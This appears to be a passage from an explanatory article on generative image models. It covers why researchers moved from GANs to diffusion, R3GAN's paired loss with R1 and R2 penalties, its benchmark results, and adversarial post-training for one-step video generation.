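In upsampling, one diffusion model makes a small image and another enlarges it. The figures are only roughly comparable. FID depends on details of the code and on the choice of real images, so Dhariwal and Nichol recalculated other models' scores where they could. They reported that their model matched BigGAN-deep with only 25 passes per image, while covering more of the data distribution.

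In "Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis" (2021), Dhariwal and Nichol gave stability as one of several reasons for preferring diffusion. They wrote that GANs often collapse without carefully chosen settings and regularisers, and that such drawbacks make them hard to scale and to apply to new kinds of data. They gave at least as much weight to variety, which GANs captured less well. They did not estimate how much each reason contributed, and their experiments did not separate the effect of a stable loss from that of a better network.

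Image quality alone does not explain why researchers moved away from GANs. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) compared StyleGAN-XL, a larger version of StyleGAN, with the diffusion model DiT, using human judgement and two automatic scores, one of which was FID. The two models had comparable results, although DiT had 675 million parameters and StyleGAN-XL had 166 million. Diffusion models also usually took longer to generate a realistic image.

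### The paired loss of R3GAN

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, argued that GANs' reputation for instability had done lasting harm to research on them. Popular GANs still used network designs close to DCGAN's, while diffusion models had adopted newer ones. Their model, R3GAN, combines a more stable loss with a modern network.

The loss comes from work by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau in 2018. It compares each generated sample with a real one:

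V = E[f(u(x) − u(G(z)))], with f(t) = −log(1 + exp(−t)).

The discriminator raises V by giving real images higher logits than generated ones, and the generator lowers V by reducing that difference. V depends only on the differences between real and generated logits, so adding the same number to all the logits doesn't change it.

The pairing is meant to prevent dropped modes. In the original game, the discriminator scores real and generated samples separately, so a generator can improve by moving all its samples just across a single boundary. Huang and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Ruoyu Sun, Tiantian Fang and Alexander Schwing, which found that the original loss has exponentially many bad local minima, while the paired loss has none that correspond to dropped modes.

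Suppose the data are the numbers 0 and 1, equally common, and the generator produces two samples, both at 0. To cover the data, one sample has to move to 1, passing through values that never occur in the data. The table gives V for the best possible discriminator at each stage.

| Position of the two samples | Original loss | Paired loss, fixed pairs | Paired loss, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
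| Both at 0 | −0.955 | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| One at 0, one between 0 and 1 | −0.693 | −0.347 | −0.173 |
| One at 0, one at 1 | −1.386 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

With the original loss, V rises before it falls, so a generator that takes small downhill steps stays collapsed. In this example, pairing removes that barrier if each generated sample always has the same real partner and the moving sample's partner is 1, because V then stays level until it falls at the end. If the pairs are random, as in the formula above, V still rises along the way, but by less than with the original loss.

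### Why R1 alone was not enough

The paired loss alone does not make training converge. In the Dirac-GAN it differs from the original loss only by a constant, so the players circle the equilibrium exactly as before. Huang and colleagues therefore added R1 and R2, and tested the combinations on Stacked MNIST, the set of three-digit colour images that Metz and colleagues had used. The images have 1,000 possible digit combinations. The networks were small and had no normalisation layers.

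| Loss | Combinations produced | KL divergence from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Original, R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired, R1 only | Training diverged | – |
| Original, R1 only | Training diverged | – |

With R1 alone, the discriminator's slope at the generated images grew without limit, and no penalty weight from 0.1 to 100 prevented this. R1 limits the slope only at real images. Near the equilibrium, the generated images lie close to the real ones, so R1 controls the slope there too. Early in training they lie far from the real ones, and a powerful discriminator can be flat at the real images but extremely steep at the generated ones. R2 limits the slope at the generated images too.

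In this experiment, the penalties stabilized training and the pairing restored the missing combinations. But R1 alone is sometimes strong enough. StyleGAN trained with it on faces, as did the simplified StyleGAN2 that Huang and colleagues started from.

Huang and colleagues also adapted the proof of Mescheder and colleagues to show that training with the paired loss converges locally with either penalty. The assumptions are nearly the same, but the discriminator's constant value around the data need not be zero because the loss depends only on differences between the discriminator's outputs.

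The theorem holds with R1 alone, yet both runs that used only R1 diverged. The theorem doesn't cover how training gets near the equilibrium, and these runs failed at that stage. It also applies to plain gradient steps on exact averages, while R3GAN trains with Adam and minibatches. The evidence for using both penalties from a random start is therefore experimental, as Huang and colleagues acknowledged.

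### From StyleGAN2 to R3GAN

Huang and colleagues removed StyleGAN2's special features and then rebuilt the model in stages to find out which parts were necessary. They trained each version on 5 million FFHQ images at 256 by 256 pixels, and each network had at most about 25 million parameters.

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Without its special features | 12.46 |
| With the paired loss, R1 and R2 | 11.65 |
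| With modern residual blocks | 9.95 |
| With wider, grouped convolutions | 7.05 |

Of the 5.4 points gained after the features were removed, only 0.8 came from the new loss and the rest came from the network design. Huang and colleagues argued that the loss made training stable enough to change the design. The Stacked MNIST results make this plausible, but no run in the sequence combined the final network with the old loss.

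R3GAN's final scores came from longer training with tuned settings. The table compares them with those of other models in the same paper. The last column gives the best score among the diffusion models that use many passes, with the number of passes in brackets, whereas R3GAN needs one pass.

| Dataset | R3GAN | Earlier GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, 256 by 256 | 2.75 | 3.78 (StyleGAN2) | 4.98 (200) |
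| FFHQ, 64 by 64 | 1.95 | 3.32 (StyleGAN2) | 2.39 (79) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 2.42 (StyleGAN2-ada) | 2.48 (35) |
| ImageNet, 32 by 32 | 1.27 | 12.3 (MSGAN) | 2.87 (1,000) |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 | 2.09 | 4.06 (BigGAN-deep) | 2.23 (79) |

StyleGAN-XL had a lower FID on each of these datasets where the paper lists its score, for example 1.52 on ImageNet at 64 by 64. But its discriminator contains a network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. FID also uses such a network, so the score can improve without the images looking better to people.

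On Stacked MNIST the full model produced all 1,000 combinations, with a KL divergence of 0.029. StyleGAN2 produced 940, WGAN-GP 959 and DCGAN 99. Huang and colleagues also measured variety by recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones. On ImageNet at 64 by 64, R3GAN's recall was 0.59, which closed most of the gap between BigGAN-deep's 0.48 and the figure of about 0.63 that many diffusion models reach.

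The model needs careful settings, although Huang and colleagues described it as free of tricks. The learning rate falls from 0.0002 to 0.00005, and the weight of both penalties falls to a tenth of its starting value during an early stage called burn-in. The weight starts at 150 for FFHQ at 256 by 256 pixels and at 0.05 for CIFAR-10. A slower-adapting version of Adam caused instability on ImageNet. Applying the penalties only once every eight minibatches, much as StyleGAN2 does, slightly worsened results on photographs and made training fail completely on Stacked MNIST. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested the model on larger ImageNet images or on text-to-image generation.

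Small datasets need different settings. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Scarcity*, trained R3GAN on about 3,600 microscope images of human embryos. With a schedule modelled on the one for FFHQ, the FID stalled at about 259. They lowered it to 36 by lengthening the burn-in, raising the penalty weight from 5 to 40 during training instead of reducing it, and training longer. They reasoned that the discriminator soon memorises a small dataset, so it needs a stronger penalty late in training.

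Pan and colleagues used the generated images to enlarge the rarest category in an embryo classifier's training set. The classifier then recognised 69% of three-cell embryos, up from 6%.

### One-step image and video generators

In large image and video generators, adversarial training has returned as a final stage after diffusion training. Diffusion models need many passes to generate an output, so a few seconds of high-definition video can take minutes even on a fast processor. A network can learn to imitate the result of many passes in one. Its images are blurry if it trains only on squared error, so adversarial training adds a discriminator that can reject blurry images.

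Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, applied this idea at ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok. They compared their model with seven other one-step image generators, and by their account of earlier methods at least six of these had also used an adversarial loss. Most earlier methods trained the new generator to match the diffusion model, which limited its quality. Lin and colleagues instead trained theirs against real images and videos:

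1. They took a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters and trained a copy to produce its result in a single pass, using squared error. The output was very blurry, but this copy became the starting generator.
2. They built the discriminator from the original diffusion model, adding layers that turn its internal features into a single logit. It also had 8 billion parameters.
3. They trained the two networks in alternation with the non-saturating loss, first on images of about 1,024 pixels across and then on two-second videos at 1,280 by 720 pixels.

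Lin and colleagues trained both networks using RMSProp without momentum, with a learning rate of 0.000005 for images and 0.000003 for videos. They used minibatches of about 9,000 images or 2,000 videos and averaged the generator's weights at the image stage.

They considered R1 essential but could not compute it directly. R1 penalises a gradient, so training with it requires the gradient of a gradient, which the standard software for very large networks did not support. They replaced it with a penalty on the change in the discriminator's output when a real image x receives a little Gaussian noise:

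λ(u(x) − u(x + noise))², with λ = 100.

For small noise of variance σ, this penalty averages about λσ times the squared slope, so it has nearly the same effect as R1. Lin and colleagues used σ = 0.01 for images and 0.1 for videos, which correspond to R1 weights of about 2 and 20. They found the penalty critical for preventing collapse. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they applied no penalty at generated samples.

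Training also collapsed when it started from the ordinary diffusion model and skipped the one-pass imitation. It collapsed again when the discriminator's input was labeled as noise-free, because the discriminator had learned to process images at many noise levels. Varying the labeled noise level at random solved the second problem.

A good starting generator brings training closer to the setting of the local theorems, where both networks begin near an equilibrium, but there is little sign that training then converged to one. Lin and colleagues stopped the image stage after 350 generator updates, before quality began to degrade, and the video stage after 300. As with BigGAN, the published model comes from a chosen point in training.

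The resulting model could generate a two-second video in a single pass. The pass took two seconds on one H100 processor, not counting the conversion into pixels. On eight H100s, the whole process, including the conversion, ran in real time. The images often had more realistic colours and finer detail than those the original model made in 25 passes. But the videos followed the text prompt less closely, and their objects and figures were less coherent. A second pass added detail, but further passes produced visible errors.
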